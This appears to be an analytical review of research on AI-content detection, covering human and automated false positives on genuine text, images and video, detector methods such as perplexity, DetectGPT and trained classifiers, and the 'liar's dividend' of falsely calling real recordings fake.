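Flaws in a recording can make viewers suspicious even when nobody has warned them. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) filmed an actor explaining how viruses work and then damaged the video without using AI. In the first study they added "ghosting", a faint duplicate of the picture that drifts ahead of and behind the original. Credibility, the average of ratings for how accurate, authentic and believable the video was, fell from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale. About 74% of people who saw the ghosted version said someone had digitally altered the video, compared with 14% of those who saw the original.

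The second study used a longer version of the video and tested three kinds of damage on 355 people. Wegmann and colleagues again asked whether the video had been digitally altered:

| Version of the genuine video | Said "altered" | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 10% | 43% |
| Mild echo on the voice | 23% | 33% |
| Sound one second late | 41% | 37% |
| Ghosting | 63% | 23% |

In a third study, with the same presenter, 54% said "altered" about a deepfake with a synthetic face and voice. Ghosting on a genuine video therefore raised at least as much suspicion as a full deepfake made with 2023 tools.

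The people who answered "altered" about the damaged versions were technically right, because the researchers had edited them. But a bad connection can also delay or distort sound in an authentic recording, and viewers can't tell whether editing or the connection caused the flaw. In signal detection terms, such flaws make real items seem more artificial. This lowers d′, so viewers flag more real items without becoming more suspicious. Something similar probably happened with the news photographs that Li's team printed and scanned.

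Viewers who suspected an alteration did not always disbelieve the content. In the second study, none of the damaged versions scored significantly lower on credibility than the untouched one, although the versions with ghosting and late sound both scored lower than the one with an echo. Across the three studies, people who thought the video was altered tended to rate it as less credible, with correlations between −0.25 and −0.40. The video taught uncontroversial facts about measles and Zika, and Wegmann and colleagues caution that news or partisan footage could produce different effects.

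### Training

Training people to spot fakes should improve their ability to tell fake from real (d′), but it can also make them more likely to judge real media fake. Chen and colleagues trained people on AI-generated faces, either by pointing out visible flaws or by explaining how software generates a face. Accuracy rose by nearly 20 percentage points on AI faces and fell by 5 on real ones, a net gain despite more false positives. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, which describes that work, cites two more studies, one of online workers and one of "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional memory for faces. In both, training made participants better at catching fakes and worse at accepting real faces.

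The clearest example of a pure change in bias comes from a bachelor's thesis, which deserves less weight than published research. In *Is it AI?*, Ederer (2025) randomly assigned 193 people either to study 78 labelled pictures before a test or to go straight to the test. Both groups were right 57.1% of the time. The trained group recognised more of the AI pictures (58.5%, compared with 46.7% for the untrained group) but also wrongly flagged more of the real photographs (44.2%, compared with 32.5%). Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.4 in both groups.

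A 30-minute lesson for 32 US government intelligence analysts had more promising results. Researchers showed them 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, chosen for ordinary flaws such as compression marks and poor focus, to teach them that a flaw does not prove an image is AI-generated. The researchers report that overall accuracy rose by 9 points from a baseline of 72%, while correct identification of real images rose by 14.2 points, with a wide margin of error of 0.7 to 27.7. On these figures, the training worked mainly by reducing false positives.

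The study's own regression estimates imply a much smaller reduction. Half of the analysts judged one set of images (A) before the lesson and another (B) after it, and the other half took them in the reverse order. The effect of training is the difference between trained and untrained analysts on the same set:

| Images | Correct before training | Correct after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, set A | 67% | 71% | 4 points |
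| Real, set B | 61% | 63% | 2 points |
| AI, set A | 78% | 87% | 9 points |
| AI, set B | 77% | 84% | 7 points |

On average, accuracy rose by about 3 points on real images and 8 on AI images. The figure of 14.2 comes from comparing two groups on real images. Analysts who moved from set B to set A improved by 10 points, while those who moved from A to B got worse by 4, and the gap between these two changes was reported as the effect of training. But set A's real photographs were easier for both trained and untrained analysts, and the gap mostly reflects that. Averaging the two changes cancels the difference between the sets and gives 3 points. The same correction reduces the reported 9-point gain in overall accuracy to between 5 and 6 points.

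The study's d′ and c, which average over the two orders, support the smaller figures. If accuracy rose from 64% to 67% on real images and from 77.5% to 85.5% on AI images after the lesson, that gives almost exactly the reported rise in d′ and slight shift in c. The analysts became better at telling the images apart, but mostly by catching more fakes. The share of real images they wrongly judged to be AI-generated fell only from about 36% to 33%. Real photographs still fared better than in the face-training studies. Some of the gain may come from practice, because no group took the second test without the lesson.

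Experience with AI also seemed to matter. Before training, analysts who said they rarely used generative AI flagged 40.5% of the real images, while those who used it daily flagged 18.5%. Each group had only about ten people, so this evidence is weak. If the pattern holds, familiarity with what the tools produce does more to keep people from flagging real images than knowing that fakes exist. In the Tom Cruise experiment, that knowledge was associated with more suspicion but no better detection.

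### The liar's dividend

People may also doubt a genuine recording because someone with a motive to discredit it says it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of falsely dismissing real evidence as fake the "liar's dividend". According to the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, they argue that such lies become more believable as the public understands deepfakes better. If so, public education about fakes could help the people whom genuine recordings expose.

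Politicians used claims of fakery to deflect criticism before generative AI. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) describe two cases in *The Liar's Dividend*. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, answered questions about images of police violence in Catalonia by talking about fake photographs. He suggested that nobody could know what was true, which the researchers call "informational uncertainty". Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his own offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes" although experts had confirmed they were genuine. He blamed his opponents, which the researchers call "oppositional rallying".

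They tested both replies in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some read about it, and in two of the experiments others watched the video. Then they saw either no response from the politician or an invented one that falsely called the story fake. The third experiment instead compared the false claim with an apology and with a plain denial.

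Across four experiments, the false claim raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal, by 0.17 standard deviations with the uncertainty reply and 0.21 with the rallying reply. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable.

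False claims of fakery mostly failed when people had watched the video. Only one of four tests found an effect, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for the rallying reply in November 2022. The same reply had no effect with video in February 2021. Schiff and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the difference. Between the two tests, the share of people who had not heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. The later test also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different pool of participants. In an article for Brookings, they suggest that false claims about video may work better as awareness of deepfakes grows.

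The difference between text and video matters because someone who doubts a written story may doubt the journalist, and has no authentic image or sound to flag as fake. The politician's replies also differed, calling the video a deepfake but the written story false. The deepfake claim is a bolder lie because it implies that someone went to the effort of fabricating the video.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from making people doubt the scandal. In three of the experiments, the false claim had no significant effect on belief in it. In the fifth, which asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, the false claim reduced belief from 44% to about 35%, but only for written scandals. People may also have warmed to a politician who fought back. In the third experiment, the false claim earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, but only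 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could be due to chance. Claiming fakery may therefore add little to the older tactic of denying a true story. Compared with silence, false claims did not reduce general trust in the media.

Because all of the scandals were true, the experiments cannot show whether an honest politician would gain as much by correctly calling a fake story fake. If the gain were equal, the reply would only make people more inclined to doubt a story, whether or not it was true. Schiff and colleagues suspect that people who truthfully say a deepfake of them is fake may also struggle to be believed.

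The video results predate the spread of today's image and video generators. In a later study using video, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that people rated a politician's leadership ability higher after a false deepfake claim than after an apology. This confirms that a politician can benefit from lying when a video exists, but it is a weaker test than comparing the lie with silence. An apology admits the offence, so the politician might have gained only by not confessing.

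Outside the laboratory, false claims that a recording is fake can fail badly. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol announced that a leaked recording of him and other political figures was AI-generated, though it was authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's post on X. In 91.4% of them the writer distrusted Ardol, and only two comments accepted his claim. Many argued that AI could not yet produce the overlapping voices, local slang and private jokes in the recording. That argument weakens as AI tools improve.

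Others simply thought Ardol untrustworthy, and Mohamed found the same habit in reactions to a fake recording. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a cloned recording of Sudan's army chief, and 82.1% of the comments expressed distrust of the post. Only about a tenth of the reasons given concerned AI, and far more were attacks on the presenter. Commenters were mostly right both times, largely because they disliked both messengers. People who judge this way could easily reject an authentic recording from a source they dislike. The sample is also narrow, because the most-liked comments show what was popular under a post, not what most listeners believed.

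A false claim of fakery can be useful even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a military commander before the International Criminal Court who says that the voice giving an unlawful order on a video is a clone. The judges may eventually reject this claim, but it can still delay the trial, force both sides to pay for experts and reduce the weight the court gives to the video.

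## How text detectors work and how often they flag human writing

A text detector computes a score from the finished text alone. Early detectors measured how predictable the words were to a language model. Some later ones compare the text with what a model might have written in its place. Most commercial detectors now apply patterns learned from labelled examples.

### Perplexity and burstiness

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then picking one, usually a likely one. A detector can run such a model over a finished text and record the probability the model gives each token. If nearly all the tokens were likely, the text may have come from a model.

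Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 3 means that the words were as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among three equally likely options. If a model gives four words in a row the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their perplexity is about 2.8. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.01, 0.2 and 0.05, it is about 11.9. A simple detector flags any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell et al., 2023) describes a threshold on average word probability as the most common way to recognise a model's text without training a detector.

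Burstiness is the variation in perplexity across a text. Detectors use it on the assumption that people mix ordinary sentences with odd ones, while a model's output stays even. According to Emi and Spero (2024), the original GPTZero combined perplexity and burstiness. Their *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* describes a competing detector that they built.

Both measures make plain human writing more likely to be flagged as AI-generated. An applicant who writes "I am writing to express my interest in the position" uses words that a model rates as likely, and so does a student who sticks to common vocabulary and short, regular sentences. Widely copied text is the extreme case. A model trained on many copies of a passage can predict nearly every word of it, so the passage has very low perplexity whoever wrote it. Emi and Spero give the Declaration of Independence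 as an example of human writing on which these methods fail.

Perplexity also depends on which model measures it. The detector's owner usually can't run the closed model that a student may have used, and has to use an open one instead. AI text then scores as less predictable than it would under the model that wrote it, which brings its scores closer to those of human text. Any threshold that still catches much of the AI text therefore also flags more human writing.

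### Comparing a text with its alternatives

A low perplexity may mean only that the subject is easy to predict. The method that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, also called DetectGPT, tries to correct for this by comparing a text with slightly altered copies of itself. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) sets out its three steps. One model makes small rewrites of the text, a second model calculates the probability of the original and of each rewrite, and the detector compares them:

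d = log p(original) − average of log p(rewrite)

A model chooses likely words, so almost any change to its text makes the text less probable, and d is positive. A person's text contains words that the model would not have chosen. Changing them raises the probability about as often as it lowers it, so d stays near zero. If an original has a log probability of −100 and its rewrites average −112, d is 12, which suggests that a machine wrote the text. If the figures are −150 and −149, d is −1, which suggests that a person wrote it. Fast-DetectGPT is a quicker version that avoids the repeated scoring by using the model's probabilities for each word.

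This comparison also fails on memorised text. Any change to a famous sentence makes it much less probable, which is the pattern DetectGPT uses to identify machine writing.

Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues published in 2024, uses two language models. It addresses a different problem, which is that an unusual prompt produces unusual text. A recipe written as a sea shanty looks improbable to a detector that has not seen the request, even if a chatbot wrote it. Binoculars therefore divides the text's perplexity by a "cross-perplexity", a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to the other model:

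score = log perplexity of the text ÷ log cross-perplexity of the two models

An unusual subject raises both numbers, so AI text about it still gets a low ratio, which the detector flags. Dividing the numbers also partly protects people who write about predictable subjects, because both numbers are then small. It does not protect a writer who keeps choosing the word the models rate most likely.

These methods do poorly on text from newer models. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on text by models released in late 2025, with thresholds that allowed a 1% false positive rate. Binoculars, running on two models from 2023, caught 42% of the AI essays, 22% of the AI creative writing and none of the AI-written scientific abstracts. Its AUROC on abstracts was 0.40, which means that in 60% of pairs it rated the human abstract as more likely to be AI-generated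 than the AI one. Most of the team works for GPTZero, which sells a competing product, and Binoculars might have done better with newer models. Still, a detector that measures predictability would be expected to do badly on abstracts, because they are among the most formulaic kinds of human writing.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

A trained classifier is a model adjusted on many texts labelled "human" or "AI" until its scores separate the two groups. Nobody specifies which features it should use, so it will flag a human text that resembles the AI examples more than the human ones, even if the resemblance has nothing to do with who wrote it.

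Adam and colleagues describe a collection of scientific papers in which the human papers were all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI versions had normal capitals. A classifier trained on that collection could learn to associate tidy formatting with AI and flag tidy human papers. GPTZero's developers search their data for such differences before training.

Material around the text can also change a verdict. Isley and colleagues stripped headers, essay questions and conversion marks from about 37,000 admissions essays before their main analysis. The cleaning changed GPTZero's label on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. Many applicants in the later years used AI, so not all 865 were false positives, but those verdicts had depended on text the applicants did not write.

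The signs of AI writing also differ from one collection of texts to another. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained four simple classifiers on countable features such as grammatical mistakes and sentence length. In one benchmark, the human texts averaged 14 grammatical mistakes and the AI texts 6, and human sentences varied in length almost twice as much. The classifiers did well by the usual measures but flagged 6% to 11% of the human texts. A careful writer who makes few mistakes and writes sentences of similar length is an obvious candidate for such a flag. In a second benchmark, the difference in mistakes nearly disappeared, and linking words, which had been more common in human texts, were more common in AI ones. One classifier's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 97 to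 67 when the classifier moved from the first benchmark to the second.

Commercial detectors use much larger training sets, and Pangram's developers also retrain their classifier on its mistakes. Emi and Spero started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For each human example used, a language model wrote a "mirror" with the same topic and length, such as a review of the same restaurant with the same number of stars. This keeps the classifier from relying on topic or length. Adding more random examples stopped helping at about 40,000 per kind of text, because most documents were easy to classify.

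They then ran the classifier over the rest of the human pool, collected documents that it wrongly flagged, made an AI mirror of each, added both to the training set and retrained it. They call this "hard negative mining". On about 4 million human documents set aside for testing, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. For Wikipedia articles, which follow a strict house style, it fell from 5.34% to 0.05%.

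Retraining directly addresses mistakes on plain and formulaic prose. When the training set pairs a bland human review with a bland AI review of the same shop, the classifier can't use blandness to tell them apart and has to rely on subtler differences. But retraining can only correct mistakes on the kinds of writing in the pool. Pangram's pool held 15 million reviews and 7 million books, but only 23,000 pieces of student writing. Emi and Spero took a version trained without any emails and tested it on messages from the bankrupt energy company Enron. They report a false positive rate of 0.8%, about forty times the overall rate, although their results table lists it as zero.

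GPTZero has also become a trained classifier. Adam and colleagues describe a neural network that sorts documents into human, AI and mixed, and say the company uses user disputes to decide what to train on next. In 2026, Epoch AI still described GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness, which fits the 2023 version better.

A detector's percentage score is easy to misread, whatever method produced it. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines an instructor whose detector returns "98% AI-generated". The figure might be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks like AI writing. Adam and colleagues note the same ambiguity in a score of 50%, which could mean that half the text is certainly AI-generated or that there is an even chance that all of it is. GPTZero's separate "mixed" category is meant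 to remove that ambiguity. Schnell also distinguishes classifying a text as machine-like from certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions, which no score based only on the finished text can do.

### The early tools

OpenAI released a detector trained on the output of its GPT-2 model well before ChatGPT, and researchers still use it as a baseline under the name RoBERTa. On January 31, 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, the company launched a new classifier for text from several providers. Its announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), said that reliably detecting all AI-written text was impossible. The tool caught 26% of AI texts and flagged 9% of human ones, according to OpenAI figures reported in the Voicebot article *AI Correction* (2023). These rates give a d′ of about 0.7, close to people's performance with news photographs,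 and a strong bias towards "human" (c ≈ +1.0). OpenAI withdrew the classifier on July 20, 2023, citing its low accuracy.

Other tools that year falsely flagged some human writing far more often. Schnell describes a test by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. In early 2024 Emi and Spero tested their competitors' commercial detectors on 1,976 documents. Originality.ai flagged 9.2% of the human-written ones, while GPTZero flagged about 2% and missed 10% of the AI texts.

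### False positives by genre and length

The broadest independent test of the next generation is the one by Jabarian and Imas. Their 1,992 human passages came from six public collections, and four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) wrote the AI counterparts, matched in topic and length. The share of human passages that each detector flagged was:

| Genre | Human passages | Average words | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram | RoBERTa |
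|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 1,000 | 967 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% | 53% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 69% |
| News | 300 | 460 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 78% |
| Blogs | 200 | 199 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 52% |
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 31% |

The commercial detectors made most of their errors on the short reviews. On passages under 50 words, the false positive rate reached 3.3% for GPTZero and 2.5% for Pangram, both on restaurant reviews, though there were only about 160 such passages in all. Originality.ai rejected some of them as too short to score.

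These are best-case figures, because Jabarian and Imas picked the threshold for each detector and genre that gave the largest gap between the detection rate and the FPR on these same texts. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A school could not tune a detector this way, because it doesn't know in advance which essays are human. With a threshold of 0.5 for every detector and genre, GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages, Originality.ai 0.1% and Pangram none. Half of the passages are long novel excerpts, though, which lowers these averages.

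GPTZero later reran the test on newer versions of the detectors. It reported one false positive for its own detector, down from about 14 in the original test, and one for Pangram. By then the texts were public, and GPTZero trains on data from the same domains.

### Setting the tolerated rate first

Jabarian and Imas also compared the detectors under their policy cap. They set each detector's threshold to keep its FPR on the human passages within the cap, then measured how much AI text it missed. The table gives the range of miss rates across the four AI models:

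| Detector | Missed at a cap of 0.5% | Missed at a cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero went from near-perfect detection to none because nearly all its scores sat at one end of the scale or the other. It flagged the same 14 or so human passages whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9. Those passages were 0.7% of the total, so meeting a 0.5% cap on false positives meant raising the threshold until the detector flagged nothing. This version of GPTZero was nearly as good as Pangram under a 1% cap, but an institution that required 0.5% would have had to drop it.

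Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01% on false flags, but their sample of 1,992 passages is too small to test it. One false flag in that sample is a rate of 0.05%, five times the cap, and they recorded that rate for Pangram, Originality.ai and RoBERTa. Checking that a detector meets the cap would take about 30,000 human texts with no false flags.

### What zero errors in 495 passages allows

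Epoch AI ran a newer test on the detector versions available in June 2026. It used 495 human-written passages of about 500 words, five from each of 99 authors, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%), of which 16 were fiction, two were from blogs and one was scientific.

Zero observed errors does not mean an FPR of zero. If the true FPR is p and the passages are independent, the chance that a detector passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a true FPR of 0.1%, a clean run of 495 would happen about 61% of the time. With 1%, it would happen less than 1% of the time. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run has a 5% chance:

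(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For n = 495 this gives 0.6%, so Epoch AI's result is compatible at 95% confidence with any false positive rate from zero to about six per thousand human texts.

The calculation assumes that the passages are independent, but Epoch AI notes that they are not fully independent. A detector that responds to an author's style is likely to flag several of that author's passages or none. At the extreme, if an author's five passages always got the same verdict, the test would amount to 99 observations and the bound would rise to 3%. If the verdicts on one author's passages had a correlation of 0.5, the 495 passages would be equivalent to about 165 independent ones, and the bound would be 1.8%. This test cannot be used to estimate the correlation for Pangram or GPTZero, because neither made any errors. Originality.ai flagged 16 fiction passages,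 which could have come from as few as four of the 33 fiction authors.

Epoch AI also tested how often detectors miss AI writing. It showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five real passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. It then had the models write on the same topics from simple prompts, which gave 297 passages of each kind. Each of the three detectors missed at most two of the simply prompted passages. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The miss rate was highest in scientific writing, at 24% to 29%, and Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations. A detector can more easily keep false positives near zero if it lets doubtful cases through, but a person who wants to avoid a flag can produce doubtful cases on purpose.

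### How good is the evidence that detectors are accurate?

The best argument for the leading detectors is that separate groups have tested them on very different human writing and found almost no false flags. Besides the two tests above, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the web pages that AI search engines cite, ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from before 2022, and neither flagged any. The results for Pangram, with the upper bound worked out as above (and its equivalent where there were one or two errors), are:

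| Test | Human texts | Flagged | Upper bound on the FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, abstracts | 5,000 | 1 | 0.09% |
| Visokay and colleagues, old web pages | 20,100 | 2 | 0.03% |

The tests used different versions of Pangram and the bounds assume independent texts, but a high FPR on ordinary published prose is hard to reconcile with this table. Detectors are also far better at identifying AI writing than the people who might replace them. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled AI-written. The officers' AUROC against those labels was 0.70, a d′ of about 0.7. Pangram's AUROC was at least 0.997 throughout Jabarian and Imas's main test, and its lowest on passages of under 50 words was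 0.963.

Different kinds of detectors also seem to make different mistakes. Visokay and colleagues ran the open version of Pangram, a trained classifier, and Binoculars on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Counting only pages that both flagged would have lowered the false positive rate to 0.3%. The overlap suggests that no common set of "AI-sounding" human pages fools every detector, and that a second flag from a different kind of detector adds evidence.

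This evidence covers a limited range of writers. Epoch AI deliberately chose well-known authors with large archives, who tend to have a distinctive style and often an editor. Neither Epoch AI nor Jabarian and Imas included student essays, where false flags do some of their worst damage and hundreds of people answer the same question in the same expected form. The texts in both studies were also mostly long.

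Isley and colleagues come closest to filling the gap. They tested applicants' essays of 250 to 500 words from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Counting only clear "AI" verdicts, Pangram flagged at most 0.1% of the essays and GPTZero, at high confidence, at most 0.3%. Because each applicant submitted about five essays, the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay was higher, at 0.2% to 0.5% for Pangram and 0.5% to 1.4% for GPTZero. Counting Pangram's "mixed" verdicts as well raises its share to between 6% and 12% of applicants, none of whom is likely to have used a chatbot.

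Some of the low rates may also reflect overlap between Pangram's training data and the test texts. Pangram's developers drew its training pool from freely available collections, and Jabarian and Imas also took their reviews, news and novels from public collections. If Pangram trained on some of those texts, hard negative mining would have removed the errors that the test was meant to measure. Such overlap is less likely for Epoch AI's archived passages, but still possible.

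A detector's false-positive rate can differ greatly from one set of human writing to another. Originality.ai flagged 0.3% of the novel excerpts in Jabarian and Imas's study and 10% of the fiction passages in Epoch AI's. The novels date from before 2000 and come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, while Epoch AI used published short fiction from web archives. The two studies also used different versions of the detector and different thresholds. A teacher who relied on the earlier figure could have seen far more false flags than expected.

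All these tests use writing from before chatbots, so none of it had been edited by one. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original 2013–2015 abstracts, but when abstracts from the same years were lightly edited with AI, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero flagged 38%.

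## Genuine images and video flagged by detectors and watermark checks

An appearance-based detector scores how much a picture's pixels resemble the output of an image generator, and can flag a genuine photograph because the photo is blurred, compressed or oddly lit. A watermark check looks for a hidden signal that an AI tool placed in the picture when it made or edited it. Blur, compression and odd lighting should not create that signal, so a false positive from a watermark check usually has another cause, such as a fault in the program that reports the result.

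### Five detectors and 15 war photographs

Blachez and colleagues ran their test in late April and early May 2026 for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. All 15 photographs related to the war between the United States and Iran. The team counted a score of 50% or more as a flag. They also had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok alter each photograph to change its meaning, for instance by adding a missile hitting a ship, and ran the altered versions through the same tools.

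| Detector | Authentic photographs flagged | Heavily altered photographs caught |
|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | unclear |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Ten of the 75 verdicts on authentic photographs (13.3%) were false positives. With so few photographs, the rate for any one tool is very uncertain. ScamAI's actual rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%, and even Hive's or Sightengine's could be near 18%. The gap between ScamAI and Hive is probably real, though, because ScamAI flagged all six photographs on which the two disagreed. If they were equally prone to error, the same tool would be wrong all six times only about once in 32 tries.

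The article gives two figures for Hive's performance on the altered photographs, nine of 15 and 73.33%, which cannot both be right. Both are below ScamAI's 12 of 15, so the two tools without false positives also missed the most altered photographs. They may have avoided false positives partly because they tend to label photographs real. AI or Not had one false positive and missed no altered photographs. The altered photographs were an unusual test, because a picture with a new flag or an added plume of smoke may still consist mostly of genuine pixels.

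The five tools often disagreed, which helps anyone who wants to discredit a genuine picture. Running all 15 authentic photographs through every tool would have produced at least one flag for between six and ten of them.

The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) is more reassuring. Its reporters ran more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots, and the tools recognised real images better than fake ones. They also did well on real video, such as iPhone recordings and downloaded news clips. The article gives no error rates for these results, so they are hard to compare with NewsGuard's. War photographs may also be harder to classify than the pictures the newspaper used.

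### Compression, blur and resharing

The makers of the three tools that produced false positives blamed image quality. Dennis Ng, a co-founder of ScamAI, told NewsGuard that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image. Rawad Baroud, ZeroGPT's chief executive, listed resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, and said that news images from conflict zones often have several of these. Anatoly Kvitnitsky of AI or Not also mentioned low image quality. NewsGuard did not vary the quality of its photographs, so its test cannot confirm these explanations, but academic experiments support some of them.

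Compression makes an image file smaller by discarding fine detail, and many detectors depend on that detail. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combined five detectors, three of which look for tiny variations between neighbouring pixels. The combination misjudged 106 of 2,000 images, with 66 false positives and 40 misses. The misjudged images were more heavily compressed, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel against 0.36 for the others. Contrast and sharpness made no measurable difference, which counts against two of Baroud's explanations, at least for this combination of detectors. Because the comparison groups false positives with misses, it does not show that compression caused the false positives.

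*Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) reports that saving images in WebP, a compressed format common on the web, raised a detector's scores for real images by 0.9 standard deviations with one underlying vision model and by 1.1 with another. Scores for AI-generated images hardly changed. If scores for real images follow a bell curve and the detector's threshold gives a false positive rate of 5% on uncompressed photographs, shifts of this size would raise that rate to between 23% and 29%.

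The same paper tests a correction that estimates the shift from real images and subtracts it from every image's score. This cut the shift for real images to 0.2 standard deviations or less. But the scores of AI-generated images had not risen, so the correction lowered them by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations, which makes those images easier to miss.

A detection method called AEROBLADE can mistake blurred photographs for AI-generated images. Most current generators compose an image in a compressed form and then expand it into pixels with a component called an autoencoder. Compressing and expanding such an image again with the same autoencoder barely changes it, whereas a sharp photograph loses some detail. AEROBLADE flags images that change little, and a blurred photograph also changes little because it has little fine detail to lose.

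In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary real photographs, then tested it on real photographs that he had slightly blurred and saved again. Across three image collections, AEROBLADE flagged 48%, 23% and 25% of the altered photographs. RIGID, which tests how an image responds to added noise, flagged between 13% and 28%. Detectors trained on examples flagged far fewer, between 2% and 13%.

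Pandey's detector shows how training can reduce this error. It learns from real photographs and from copies of them passed through an autoencoder, which stand in for AI-generated images. The copies are slightly blurry, so the detector could learn to treat blur as a sign of AI. Pandey therefore added a third set, the same photographs with an equivalent amount of ordinary blur, and labelled them real. With this set, the share of degraded photographs in the first collection that one version of the detector flagged fell from 30% to 5%. For another version, the share fell from 40% to 4%, but the detection rate also fell by 8.6 percentage points. Pangram's developers similarly retrained their text classifier on human documents that it had wrongly flagged.

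Degrading a photograph does not always make it look more artificial to a detector. Li and colleagues also used RRDataset, the collection from their study of human judgement, to test 17 detectors. The test covered 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images as originals, as copies shared two to six times on platforms such as WhatsApp and X, and as re-digitised copies. Results for six of the detectors and for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that they asked for a verdict, were:

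| Tool | Real originals flagged | Reshared real images flagged | Re-digitised real images flagged | Reshared AI images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 4% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| DNF | 1% | 6% | 0% | 9% |
| SAFE | 12% | 1% | 1% | 99% |
| Freq-Net | 18% | 1% | 22% | 96% |
| Fusing | 8% | 1% | 26% | 93% |
| GramNet | 25% | 24% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 10% | 23% | 21% |

Across the 17 detectors, the false positive rate on reshared photographs ranged from 0.4% to 29.7%. Twelve of them flagged fewer real photographs after resharing, and the median false positive rate fell from 11.8% to 7.5%. This was mostly not an improvement, because 14 of the 17 also missed more AI-generated images. SAFE, for example, flagged almost nothing after resharing, and the share of AI images it caught fell from 98% to less than 1%.

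The makers' explanation is therefore right for some detectors and wrong for others. Compression erases the traces that a generator leaves, so a detector that looks for those traces will pass a generated picture as real. Compression also removes fine detail, which makes a genuine photograph look generated to a detector that treats missing detail as suspicious. Users of detection websites usually cannot tell which kind of evidence the tool relies on.

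Resharing and re-digitisation also affected the same detector differently. Fusing flagged 8% of the original photographs, 1% after resharing and 26% after printing, scanning or photographing. General-purpose models were especially prone to errors after re-digitisation, and nine of the ten that Li and colleagues tested flagged more real images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's false positive rate rose from 5% to 15%. These models are several generations old, but the finding matters because many people now ask a chatbot whether a picture is real, sometimes by uploading a photograph of a newspaper or a screen.

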